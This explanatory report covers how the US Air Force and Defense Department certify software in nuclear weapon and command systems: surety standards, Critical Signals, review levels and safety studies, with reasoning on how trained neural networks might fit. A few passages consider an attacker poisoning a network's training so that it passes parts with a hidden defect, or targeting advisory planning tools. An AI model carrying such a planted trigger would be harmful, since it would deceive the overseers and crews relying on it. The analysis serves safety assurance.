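# Nuclear safety certification of software in weapon and command systems

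## What nuclear certification asks of software

The United States military uses nuclear safety certification to check that equipment, people and software can handle nuclear weapons safely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that sets overall policy, requires the military to certify procedures, personnel, hardware, software and facilities before using them in nuclear operations. Engineers independent of the developer must examine the code of the most sensitive software before it may carry the signals that arm, launch or release a weapon. The fullest public rules for that examination are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual numbered DAFMAN 91-119.

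The manual does not mention machine learning. Its requirements fit code that programmers write themselves. A neural network gets its behaviour from training on examples, and it is unclear whether examiners could certify one under rules like these.

### The weapon system, its surety and its critical functions

Certification covers much more than the warhead. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, personnel and special vehicles. For a land-based missile, the system includes the missile, the control centre from which a crew monitors and launches it, and the communication links that carry orders to the crew. For a bomb, it includes the aircraft, the cockpit controls and displays, and the rack that holds and releases the bomb. The hardware criteria of the Department of the Air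 Force (2023) have separate chapters for missiles, aircraft, test equipment, storage buildings and ground vehicles, and even cover hoists.

Software runs in many of these places, including test sets that never leave the maintenance bay. A fault in a test set could send a stray signal to a weapon component or pass a damaged component as sound.

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapon systems, and also the programme that assures them. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear compatibility standard, *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, lists the same three elements. The Defense Department's directive lists safety, security and control, but its full definition also covers any loss of weapon effectiveness, which brings it closer to the Air Force's.

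The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter for general readers, describes the aim as two demands: the weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. These demands are in tension because reliability concerns what has to work, while safety concerns how things fail. A missile that stays in its silo after a valid order is unreliable but, in this sense, safe. The department's four surety standards detail the second demand, with requirements against accidental yield, unauthorized use, inadvertent use and loss of security.

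Most of the danger comes from a few operations. The Air Force defines a critical function as one that "readies a nuclear weapon for use". Critical Signals are the messages and actions that help to activate such a function or to disable it for safety. The Air Force's hardware criteria name six critical functions and set numerical limits on how often faults may activate most of them.

| Critical function | What it does | Probability of accidental activation must be below |
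|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Unlocks the use of the weapon, for example through a coded lock | No figure |
| Prearming | Sets up the weapon so that arming, launch or release starts the detonation sequence | 1 in a million per delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Launching | Ignites the rocket motor and sends the missile on its way | 1 in 10 million per missile lifetime for accidental ignition; 1 in a trillion for an inadvertent programmed launch |
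| Releasing | Separates the weapon from the aircraft | 1 in a million per weapon station, over the system's lifetime, with the release system locked; 1 in 1,000 per unlocking with it unlocked |
| Arming | Readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will fire it | 1 in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
| Navigation validation | Confirms that a guided weapon will reach an authorized target | 1 in 1,000 per missile |

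The strictest figure applies to inadvertent programmed launch, which the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) defines as a missile unintentionally entering its countdown and flying to a predetermined target. All the figures cover faults and failures rather than a person who wants the weapon to launch, because nobody can assign a failure rate to intent. For that case, the hardware criteria instead contain a design rule that no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts may be enough to cause a critical function before authorized nuclear actions begin.

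### Why software is a special case

A positive requirement states what a system must do, such as "The missile launches when the crew enters a valid code." Engineers can demonstrate this by entering a valid code on a test rig and watching for the launch command. They will want to repeat the test under different conditions, but each success is direct evidence that the system meets the requirement.

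A negative requirement states what a system must never do, such as "The missile does not launch without a valid code." It covers far more cases than its positive counterpart. Trying a wrong code and seeing no launch shows only that the system met the requirement for that code at that moment. The requirement also covers every other wrong code, a code that arrives incomplete or while the computer is restarting, a memory fault that flips the result of the check, and any route through the program that reaches the launch command without passing the check. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed tools for this kind of review, used the same missile example in an undated summary and noted that engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable.

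Suppose a team wanted to demonstrate the one-in-a-trillion limit by testing alone. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. To demonstrate a limit of 10⁻¹², it would therefore need to simulate about three trillion missile lifetimes without a failure, which would take about 95,000 years at one per second.

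Trying every input is no better. A routine that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a billion tests per second would need roughly 585 years to try them all. This count leaves out the program's internal state, meaning whatever its memory holds when the input arrives. Each bit of memory that can affect the outcome doubles the number of cases. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a rare fault. If only one pair of numbers triggers the fault, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it.

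Hardware designers face negative requirements too, but they can use physical properties to meet them. In a modern warhead, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside electrical energy, and a switch called a stronglink lets energy through only after receiving a specific pattern of pulses. Another part, the weaklink, must work for the weapon to detonate, and its designers make it fail at lower levels of heat or shock than the stronglink can survive. A fire therefore disables the weapon before the stronglink fails. Engineers can measure those levels and leave a margin between them. Software has no comparable margin, since changing one bit can turn a rejected command into an accepted one.

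Designers can still reduce the demands on software by denying it what it would need to cause harm. Under the Department of the Air Force's software manual, the program may not contain the prearming pattern in directly usable form, and it may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. The manual also suggests placing a small separate device between the main processor and a critical function, solely to shut the function off if regular "keep alive" messages from the processor stop. Such measures reduce the number of programs that need the most scrutiny, but the negative requirement still applies to those that do.

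The Defense Department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event and adds that this does not imply absolute assurance, so certification does not guarantee safety. Some safety requirements specify what the software must do, rather than what it must not do. For example, when an operator withdraws consent, the software has to return the weapon to a safe state, and failing to do so is a safety failure.

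### Written programs and trained networks

Since testing cannot cover every case, examiners also reason about the program itself. Ordinary software suits this well. A programmer writes source code in a language such as C or Ada, with statements like "if the code is valid and both operators have consented, send the command". A second program, the compiler, translates the source code into an executable, the ones and zeros that the processor runs. Examiners can search the source code for every statement that sends the launch command and work backwards to the conditions that lead to it. A single argument of this kind can rule out millions of inputs, provided that the executable corresponds to the source code.

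A neural network, by contrast, is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a common design, a layer computes *y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* is a table of numbers, *b* is a list of offsets and *f* is a simple fixed rule such as "replace negative values with zero". The entries of *W* and *b* are the weights. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has just over a million weights, and large language models have billions or more.

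Engineers set these weights through training rather than choosing them one by one. The weights start at more or less random values. The training program feeds examples through the network, measures the error *L* in its output, and calculates how a small change in each weight *w* would alter that error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size. After many repetitions the network may, say, tell aircraft from birds in radar returns. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples, to adjust a network that already works.

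The network's inference program can be short and readable, and its source code consists largely of instructions to multiply and add. No line in it describes a wing or a bird. Any such distinctions the network makes are spread across its weights, and nobody wrote them down. Fine-tuning can therefore change what the system does without changing its source code or executable.

### Five assumptions about code

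The Air Force's requirements for reviewing nuclear software rest on five assumptions about software. These assumptions come from requirements in different chapters of the manual, which does not list them together.

- Execution is deterministic, so that the same input in the same state leads to the same result. Developers must follow coding standards that mandate deterministic execution. Software that cancels Critical Signals or makes the weapon safe may not use any algorithm with random execution.
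- The code is readable. Reviewers evaluate the source code itself, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited", including code that a tool generated.
- The executable is rebuildable. The reviewers should compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered.
- The version is fixed. A program must have no ability to modify its own instructions, and only the exact configuration that passed certification may go into service.
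- The software has no hidden function. In the strictest review, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, examiners must verify that the system performs authorized functions on authorization "and nothing else", and they search for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes.

The manual uses "should" for readable code and the bit-for-bit comparison, but its rules on determinism, self-modification, fielded versions and hidden functions are mandatory. The requirements also depend on one another. An examiner can argue that a program contains no hidden function only after reading its source code, and that argument applies to the fielded weapon only if the executable matches the source code, behaves the same way each time and stays unchanged.

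### Limits of the public record

Much of the evidence about how certification works in practice is classified or redacted. The Defense Department's separate directive on the safety and security of nuclear command and control is classified. A category of information called Sigma 14 covers the vulnerability of weapons to deliberate unauthorized detonation, and the department bars people with access to it from two-person teams that may come close to a weapon. The Black Vault's online collection *Nuclear Weapons Surety Reports* does include declassified annual reports to the President for 1985 to 1989.

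The Air Force's record is the fullest. A naval counterpart, NPFC's *Nuclear Weapons Systems, Safety, Design, and Evaluation Criteria* (1993), covers systems under the Naval Air Systems Command, and a standards catalogue lists it as inactive. The Air Force publishes its rules far more freely than its results. Independent reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements about their methods, and their reports go directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which grants safety design certification. One of the few outside accounts comes from Analytic Design Laboratories, which wrote that budget pressure had narrowed reviews from whole programs to changes and their effects, and that reviewers had missed some problems in older code as a result. The company gave no examples, and it was selling a remedy for the problem it described.

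The public text of the software manual dates from March 2020, with changes from August 2022. The Safety Center was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new edition later that year, according to the Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

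## The Defense Department's safety standards and the Safety Group's reviews

The Air Force's software manual applies the four surety standards, which cover every US nuclear weapon system. The Department of Defense developed the standards in 1960 and later revised them to cover digital threats. Until that revision, they had "not substantively changed", according to Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official quoted in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The revision appears in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that replaced the 2013 directive.

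| Standard | What the military must prevent | What this implies for software |
|---|---|---|
| First | A nuclear yield from a jettisoned weapon, or from one in an accident or incident | It must send no signal that could help such a weapon detonate |
| Second | Deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing, unless war orders or a competent authority direct it | It must refuse unauthorized commands and give insiders no way around the check |
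| Third | Inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal and credible abnormal environments | No fault, bad input or loss of power may cause it to start one of these operations |
| Fourth | Unauthorized access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorized use | Intruders must not be able to alter it or send it commands |

The standards do not mention software, so the last column is an interpretation.

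The fourth standard changed most. The Department of Defense's 2013 directive required only "adequate security" of nuclear weapons. The new version covers "digital means", which include access through hardware, firmware and software. However, the digital wording does not yet appear to bind reviewers, because modified standards take effect only after the department issues new implementing rules and the services revise theirs. The main implementing document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), still has the old wording. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list published under the department's newer name, showed no change to that manual since May 2021. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implements both the new instruction and the old manual.

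### What the wording means

The standards rely on "positive measures", which the Department of Defense defines as procedures, safeguards and design features expressly meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The department's manual treats these measures as layers that together give "acceptable assurance", so software does not have to meet a standard alone. For example, the military can keep a necessary part in separate, secure storage until an order authorizing use arrives.

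The Defense Department does not specify how many layers are enough. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for warhead design, sets a minimum for its own operations with nuclear explosives. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires one measure that interrupts every credible path to an unintended detonation, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails.

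"Deliberate" and "inadvertent" refer to people's intent, which determines which analysis covers an event. An unauthorized launch analysis, which supports the second standard, is a search for ways people could defeat the system's safeguards. An inadvertent launch analysis, which supports the third, usually relies on probabilistic risk assessment or a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted launch back to the failures and errors that could cause it. A dangerous line of code belongs in the unauthorized launch analysis if a programmer planted it, and in the inadvertent launch analysis if it was a mistake. The cause could be harder to establish with a neural network, because the weights might not show whether an attacker corrupted the training examples or ordinary training went wrong.

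An abnormal environment is one in which the military does not expect a weapon to remain fully reliable, such as a fire or a crash. The weapon may stop working, but it must not prearm, arm, launch or release itself. The 2024 instruction does not define "credible". In practice, what counts as credible depends on each weapon's stockpile-to-target sequence, a document that describes the conditions the weapon may meet between storage and delivery. The Department of Defense manual says that credible combinations of abnormal environments may not have had extensive testing. Combinations matter for software because a fire could damage a sensor and interrupt the power at the same time.

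The manual also limits the probability that malfunctioning warhead components cause a premature detonation before launch. This probability may not exceed 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal environments, or 1 in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones. Both limits assume that the warhead receives no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control. They therefore do not cover a wrong command from a computer in the aircraft or launch centre, which the rest of the weapon system, including its software, must prevent.

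### The Safety Group and its studies

The Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group judges whether a weapon system as a whole meets the four standards. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual already required the military departments to have such groups conduct safety studies. A military department convenes a group for a particular study and disbands it once the report is complete.

Under the department's current manual, the chair must hold at least the rank of colonel, Navy captain or civilian equivalent. Members normally rank no more than one grade lower and need extensive experience with nuclear weapon systems. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) gives the chair to the Air Force Safety Center's chief of weapons safety, who votes only to break a tie. Six organizations have permanent votes:

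- Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment
- Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates its missiles and nuclear bombers
- the Air Force headquarters office for strategic deterrence
- the headquarters office for security forces
- the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Defense Department body that supports nuclear surety
- the Department of Energy

Other organizations, including the Navy, US Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, vote when a study concerns their work.

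No voting member of the Safety Group may have direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the system under review. But the U.S. Air Force expects members to represent their organizations' interests, and one of those organizations develops Air Force weapon systems, so the group is less separate from the developers than this rule suggests. Members who disagree with the majority can sign a minority opinion, which is included in the report. The Air Force must explain any difference between its own assessment and the group's.

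The group can conduct six types of study during a system's life.

| Study | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Before full-scale engineering development | Find safety concerns while the design is still cheap to change |
| Preliminary | Normally before the critical design review | Find deficiencies in the detailed design |
| Interim | Optional, after significant design changes | Check whether the system can still meet the standards |
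| Preoperational | Before the system enters service | Decide whether it meets the standards, and draft its safety rules |
| Operational safety review | Within two years of the first rules or deliveries, then at least every five years | Re-examine the system in the light of experience |
| Special | When a specific concern or change arises | Investigate an accident, unsafe condition or modification, including a software modification |

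A study can find that the system meets the standards, that it does not, or that the group cannot verify whether it does. In the last case, the group may still draft rules that permit continued operation. The Department of Defense also allows this when it has identified a specific vulnerability. The system's software must still be certified. If conditions are hazardous, the chair may recommend immediate limits or a halt.

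### The evidence on software

At least 30 days before a study, members receive a data package with a technical description of the system, its operating plan, its safety features, and its current or draft safety rules. The program office, which manages the system's development, supplies design documents. If the chair requires it, an independent agency also prepares a Technical Nuclear Safety Analysis. The group reviews the two kinds of launch analysis where they apply, and any available risk assessments. It also receives summaries of accidents and inspection results.

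The Safety Group gets its evidence about software from these documents. The manual calls for the group to review "related software and physical security analyses" alongside the launch analyses, but its list of study materials does not include source code. During operational reviews, members watch crews handle, load and maintain weapons, using training weapons where possible. The rules do not require members to read the code or test it themselves.

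The U.S. Air Force states that a Safety Group study is not a safety design certification of the software. That certification comes from the Safety Center, which relies on the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis for the most sensitive programs. The group can report software deficiencies and recommend that the Air Force treat a program as a critical component. But if the earlier analysis missed a hidden function, the group would have little chance of finding it.

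### Safety rules and their approval

Safety rules limit how the military may operate a weapon system. General rules apply to all systems. For example, at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task. Specific rules cover the features of a single system and can be proposed only in preoperational studies, operational reviews and special studies.

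The group drafts these rules but cannot approve them. The Air Force's Chief of Safety approves the service's package and sends it to the Defense Department. Officials there circulate it to the Joint Staff, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment makes the final decision.

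Under the Department of Defense manual, officials must resolve objections from the Joint Staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before seeking approval, but need only consider those from the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) also allows its officials to take unresolved issues to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, or to the council's safety committee.

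The manual allows 42 days from the end of a study to the Under Secretary's approval. For a new weapon system, the Air Force plans for up to 225 days. The Under Secretary can grant a six-month interim approval, which allows storage, maintenance and training but bars the use of nuclear weapons in exercises.

Approval also depends on the system's description and safety features staying substantively the same as those the group considered. A software change that alters a safety feature can therefore undermine the basis for the rules, even if their wording still seems suitable.

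### Design and operational certification

Safety rules are one of four parts of design certification under the Department of the Air Force instruction *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last changed in March 2026).

| Part | What it establishes | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The delivery system or equipment works with the weapon physically, functionally and in the expected environment | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |
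| Nuclear safety design | Hardware, software and facilities meet the safety criteria, including those in the software manual | Air Force Safety Center |
| Safety rules | The system meets the surety standards when its operators follow the rules | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Technical orders | Instructions for operating and maintaining the system are complete, accurate and safe | The office that manages the technical orders |

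Not every project needs all four, and safety design certification does not always require full compliance with every criterion. If a design departs from one, the program manager must assess the likelihood and consequences of harm, and a designated authority must formally accept the risk. The assessment may be qualitative, which matters for software because engineers often have no meaningful failure rate to report.

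Operational certification follows. The command that will use the system trains its personnel, confirms their reliability and, where required, conducts an initial nuclear surety inspection. The system's nuclear certification is complete when the first unit qualifies, but later units must also qualify before taking on the nuclear mission. An item with only design certification may not be used to support nuclear operations.

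### Work by other agencies and the Navy

The Energy Department certifies the safety of the nuclear weapon itself. After a joint review with the Defense Department, it records the certification in its final development report, and the Defense Department accepts the weapon as certified. The military can also accept support equipment and software that the Energy Department developed for a particular weapon. Under the Department of Defense manual, this acceptance takes effect when officials approve a retrofit order for the weapon and incorporate it into the joint technical manuals. Each military department still evaluates how it will use the equipment, and a Safety Group may restrict even certified equipment that it considers unsafe in military operations.

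Certifying the connection between an aircraft and a weapon requires both the Defense and Energy departments. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, through Sandia National Laboratories, to decide whether the aircraft's system for monitoring and controlling weapons needs testing. The tests check that the system works as specified and that the aircraft is electrically compatible with the weapons it will carry.

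The Department of Defense makes the National Security Agency responsible for minimum standards to protect cryptographic material. The agency also works with the military departments and the Energy Department to look for vulnerabilities in the software, firmware and hardware that the Defense Department uses in nuclear weapon systems. The instruction defines certification as a determination by the relevant military department, so approval of an encryption device would not by itself certify the launch system around it.

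The Navy follows the same Defense Department manual, with the same four standards, types of safety study and final approval of safety rules. But it sets its own design criteria and certification procedures, so its methods for examining software may differ from the Air Force's. The Navy can vote in Air Force studies that concern its work, and the Air Force assigns a member to another service's study when both services use the same weapon system.

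### The path of one software change

Suppose a program office wants to change the software that a bomber uses to monitor and control its nuclear weapons. Under the Department of the Air Force instruction, the program manager first works with the command that flies the bomber to decide whether the change could affect its nuclear certification. If so, the program office submits a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes what the new software does and assesses its effect on compatibility, safety design, safety rules, technical orders and operational certification.

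A team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the organizations responsible for each part of certification. If none of them requires further work, the team issues a letter confirming that the change does not affect certification.

This screening depends heavily on how the program office describes the change. The Department of Defense requires recertification for significant modifications, defined as those that could degrade nuclear surety, but determining whether a change could do so may itself require a detailed analysis. Screening would be harder for a retrained neural network, because the description might not capture how its behaviour had changed.

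If the change needs certification, the team drafts a basic Certification Requirements Plan that lists the necessary tasks and documents. The program manager adds how and when the office will complete them. The responsible organizations sign the plan, and the Nuclear Weapons Center approves it. If the project changes, the program manager must update the plan and obtain new signatures.

The office then carries out the plan. The Center may require tests on the aircraft to check compatibility. The office submits a Nuclear Surety Evaluation for safety design, which shows how the software meets the criteria and includes any risks that officials have accepted. The Safety Center issues a certification letter if it is satisfied. If the change significantly alters the bomber's design or mission, the plan may also call for a Safety Group study. The group may find the current rules adequate, or it may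 draft new ones for the Under Secretary's approval. Technical staff update the instructions for crews and maintainers where necessary.

Once the design work is complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center can sign a Design Certification Summary. The bomber command then completes any operational certification the plan requires. After that, the commander signs a Nuclear Certification Summary and the Center updates its list of certified items. The program office releases the software through a technical order, with the bomber command's authorization. The Air Force may release it earlier for training or conventional missions, but crews may not use it in nuclear operations until certification is complete. Any later modification that could affect the certification requires a new impact statement.

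## Which software counts as nuclear critical

Most software in a weapon system has no effect on its nuclear weapons. The Air Force's strictest review is mainly for nuclear critical software, which can initiate or alter a Critical Signal or block a command that makes the weapon safe. To identify this software, the program office traces every Critical Signal through the system. Its analysis must list every component on the signal's path, the effect each could have, and what protects the signal along the way. If a project involves components on or next to that path, the office includes the analysis in its Nuclear Certification Impact Statement.

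### Critical Signals and human intent

A Critical Signal begins with human intent, which the Department of the Air Force's software manual defines as an authorized person's action to engage a critical function. The signal ends when the function activates. In a bomber, for example, a crew member might operate the prearm control, a computer would turn that action into a message, and a data bus would carry it to the weapon.

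Six types of signal correspond to the six critical functions: authorize, prearm, launch, release, arm and navigation validation. Navigation validation also covers targeting data, which the system must protect as a Critical Signal. The seventh type, the Safing Command, returns the weapon and weapon system to a safe state.

The manual makes it harder to use a weapon than to stop its use. Software may issue the final launch or release signal only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident, such as prearming the weapon and then releasing it. A single action must be enough to withdraw consent. Designers should also avoid systems that perform a critical function unless someone intervenes, such as automatic prearming that the operator must flip a switch to prevent.

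The system can send a Safing Command without a person starting it, because the manual treats human intent to make a weapon safe as implicit. The system should send the command when an operator withdraws consent, when it detects a failure that could affect Critical Signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would no longer match the operator's intent. Safing Commands take priority over all other messages.

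### When a component can affect a signal

A component on the signal's path is nuclear critical only if it can affect the signal in a way that matters for safety. The manual gives two tests, and meeting either one is enough:

- **Interpretation:** its designers gave the component the ability to work out what the signal means.
- **Alteration:** the component could change the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or prevents a return to a safe state. This does not apply if the receiver can verify the signal's integrity and validity.

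The manual's example is a relay that converts a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the relay cannot interpret the data, and encryption or a similar mechanism protects the signal, the relay cannot meaningfully alter the signal and therefore has no safety impact on it.

Encryption alone does not always prevent alteration. In one simple method, the sender combines a message *m* with a secret key *k* to produce *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of *m* that lines up with a 1 in *k*. A relay that flips a bit of *c* also flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even without access to *m* or *k*. The receiver can detect this if the sender adds an authentication tag, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being correct, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

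A tag does not protect against the loss of a message. If a relay loses a prearm signal, the weapon becomes less reliable, but if it loses a Safing Command, the weapon could stay prearmed. Under the manual, software that could prevent a Safing Command is nuclear critical, so whether a relay is critical may depend on which signals it carries. The manual's "keep alive" device can reduce the risk that a lost Safing Command leaves the weapon prearmed.

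The boundary therefore depends on cryptography. If an attacker broke the protection on a signal, a relay could alter the signal undetected and would become nuclear critical without any change to its own code. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models, though not in the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The National Security Agency certifies the software in its own encryption equipment. The Air Force accepts that software without further design certification only if it was built and runs under the same conditions as when it qualified.

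### How the Air Force assigns a review

The Air Force has three levels of review for nuclear software. The strictest is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA). In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), independent reviewers check that the software meets safety requirements but assume that any faults are unintentional. The third, Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, is a retest after a change that is unlikely to affect Critical Signals, and the developer may perform it.

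The Air Force Safety Center chooses the review using guidelines based mainly on the component's role.

| The component's role | Usual review |
|---|---|
| Initiates, interprets, validates or could alter a Critical Signal | NSCCA |
| Shares unpartitioned memory with nuclear critical software | NSCCA |
| Protects the weapon from intruders or abnormal environments without human involvement | NSCCA |
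| Contributes to that protection with human involvement | NSATE |
| Carries targeting data within the aircraft or missile | NSATE |
| Provides navigation information | NSATE, with exceptions |
| Carries Critical Signals using software written for the weapon system | NSATE |
| Tests weapon components, where an error could compromise safety | NSATE |
| Does not normally affect Critical Signals, but has changed and exchanges data with software that does | Regression testing |

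Some components need a strict review because of where they run. A program that only draws maps would need an NSCCA if it shared memory with nuclear critical software, since a fault in the map program could overwrite the other program's data. Designers can avoid this by running the two on separate processors or by using an operating system that keeps their memory separate.

Even when a relay passes both tests for safety impact, the guidelines call for an NSATE if the developer wrote its software specifically for the weapon system. A later update to a relay that cannot interpret a well-protected signal may need only regression testing. The Safety Center can also require regression testing when small changes across several releases could together affect Critical Signals.

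### Three imagined neural networks

The guidelines do not mention neural networks, but they can apply to them because they assign reviews by function. The manual's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation, so a network's weights would presumably count as software.

Suppose a guided missile has an inertial system, which tracks movement from a known starting point, and a radar that observes the terrain. A neural network combines their data to estimate the missile's position. This network would most likely need an NSCCA because its estimate affects navigation validation. If the missile were 5 kilometres off course, a correct estimate would cause validation to fail, and the weapon would prevent a nuclear yield. If the network wrongly placed the missile on course, validation could succeed and the weapon could detonate in the wrong place.

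The inertial system and radar might not need an NSATE. The guidelines exempt independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena, presumably because one can reveal an error in the other. But this protection would depend on the network correctly handling disagreements between them. The guidelines also exempt navigation information that can only block a Critical Signal and plays no part in navigation validation, so a network that can only veto a release might not need an NSATE either.

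Suppose a maintenance crew uses a network to decide from a component's electrical readings whether the crew can install it. This test software would need an NSATE if the component is critical, or if the network could pass a damaged part that the system needs to make the weapon safe. An NSATE does not look for sabotage, so the reviewers would not be checking whether an attacker had trained the network to pass parts with a particular hidden defect.

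The guidelines do not call for another NSATE when engineers change only constants that set a test's limits, such as raising the maximum acceptable voltage from 5.1 to 5.2. The wording does not address whether retraining a neural network qualifies for this exception. It probably should not, because although the weights are also constants once training ends, changing them can alter how the network judges every reading.

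A network that analyses intelligence and recommends a target would probably not need nuclear safety design certification if a commander approves the target and a crew member enters the coordinates into the aircraft. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data". The exemption mentions only this software, but the same reasoning seems to apply to other advisory software, since a Critical Signal begins with a person's action.

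Once the crew member enters the coordinates, the system must protect them as a Critical Signal, and the software that carries them through the aircraft normally needs an NSATE. If the network had recommended the wrong coordinates, the certified software would protect them just as it would the right ones.

### Should certification stop at human intent?

Drawing the line at a person's action makes sense because it keeps certification manageable. Things such as maps, weather forecasts, intelligence reports and conversations with colleagues all influence military decisions. Certifying every program behind them would be impractical and would make ordinary planning software very slow to update. A clear boundary also lets reviewers concentrate on software that could activate a weapon without anyone's consent.

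Safety requirements for advice are also hard to write. Reviewers can check that software never sends a launch command without a valid code, because both the code and the command have exact definitions. A requirement such as "never recommend a bad target" lacks that precision, because what counts as a bad target depends on military aims, law and uncertain intelligence. The surety standards allow deliberate use when a competent authority directs it, and they contain no criteria for judging whether the authority's decision is wise.

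The main problem with this boundary is that a person can perform the required action without being able to check the advice behind it. If a planning tool gives a latitude one degree off, the location will be wrong by about 111 kilometres. A crew member who carefully copies that latitude confirms only that the copy matches the tool's output. The action still satisfies the definition of human intent, although the crew member intended to attack somewhere else.

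Adding more people may not solve this. If two people each had an independent 10% chance of missing an error, both would miss it about 1% of the time. But if both relied on the same network's analysis, they could easily miss the same error, which could raise that figure to nearly 10%. An attacker would also have a reason to target the planning tool, because doing so would avoid the certified software's defences.

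The exemption is more convincing for tools whose output people can check in the time available. A person can check a fuel calculation with another method, or a route against a map. Checking a network's judgement about an adversary's intentions, based on thousands of reports, could take longer than the decision allows. The manual does not distinguish between these cases. Other policies require human control over nuclear decisions, but human control does not establish whether the software gives people sound information.

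### Launch centres and the wider command system

The systems that inform and deliver a decision are part of nuclear command, control and communications, often shortened to NC3. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019) lists five functions that these systems support:

- force management, which includes deploying and maintaining nuclear forces
- planning for the use of nuclear weapons
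- monitoring friendly forces, adversaries and events
- decision-making about nuclear weapons
- force direction, which means preparing, sending and authenticating orders, including orders to end an operation

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 individual systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on the ground, in the air and in space. Different services and commands own them, although US Strategic Command has been the single operational commander for NC3 since a 2018 review. Public nuclear safety rules clearly cover only some of these systems.

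| System | Position under the public nuclear safety rules |
|---|---|
| Launch control centres | Certified as part of the missile weapon system |
| Message handling | Unclear for software that only delivers orders to a crew |
| Early warning | Apparently outside the software manual, because it sends no Critical Signal |
| Planning tools | Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt; other tools that only advise people also seem to fall outside |

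Launch control centres are the most clearly covered. The Department of the Air Force's certification instruction treats them as part of the intercontinental ballistic missile system rather than as buildings. The department's hardware criteria prohibit the weapon system from holding enough information to generate a launch before it receives an Emergency Action Message, the order that reaches the crew through command channels. The information that authorizes a launch must be separate from the launch command, and each control point must be able to inhibit an unauthorized signal.

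Message systems are harder to classify. The hardware criteria require the information that authorizes a weapon's use to arrive securely through command channels. But the software manual describes the authorize signal as the entry of a code into the weapon's lock or a similar mechanism. A system that delivers the message to a crew does its work before the code is entered, so it may fall outside the software review even if the message is essential for a launch. A system that sent the code directly to the weapon would be much more closely connected to the Critical Signal.

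The Air Force groups its NC3 radios, terminals, messaging and conferencing equipment into a weapon system called the AN/USQ-225. It says the system excludes early warning radar and planning systems. It also treats communications satellites as external dependencies, which engineers consider only when they integrate, test and certify the larger network. Calling this equipment a weapon system does not establish that all its software needs nuclear safety design certification.

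Command systems have other safeguards. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014), a superseded edition of the same instruction, listed the rules then governing their safety, security and custody. These covered physical security, sensitive information, technical performance and protection from electromagnetic pulses. The list did not include the surety directive or the software manual, although the instruction separately required nuclear weapon systems to meet the surety standards. Some of the listed documents, such as the Defense Department's directive on command and control, are secret and could contain software requirements that the public rules lack.

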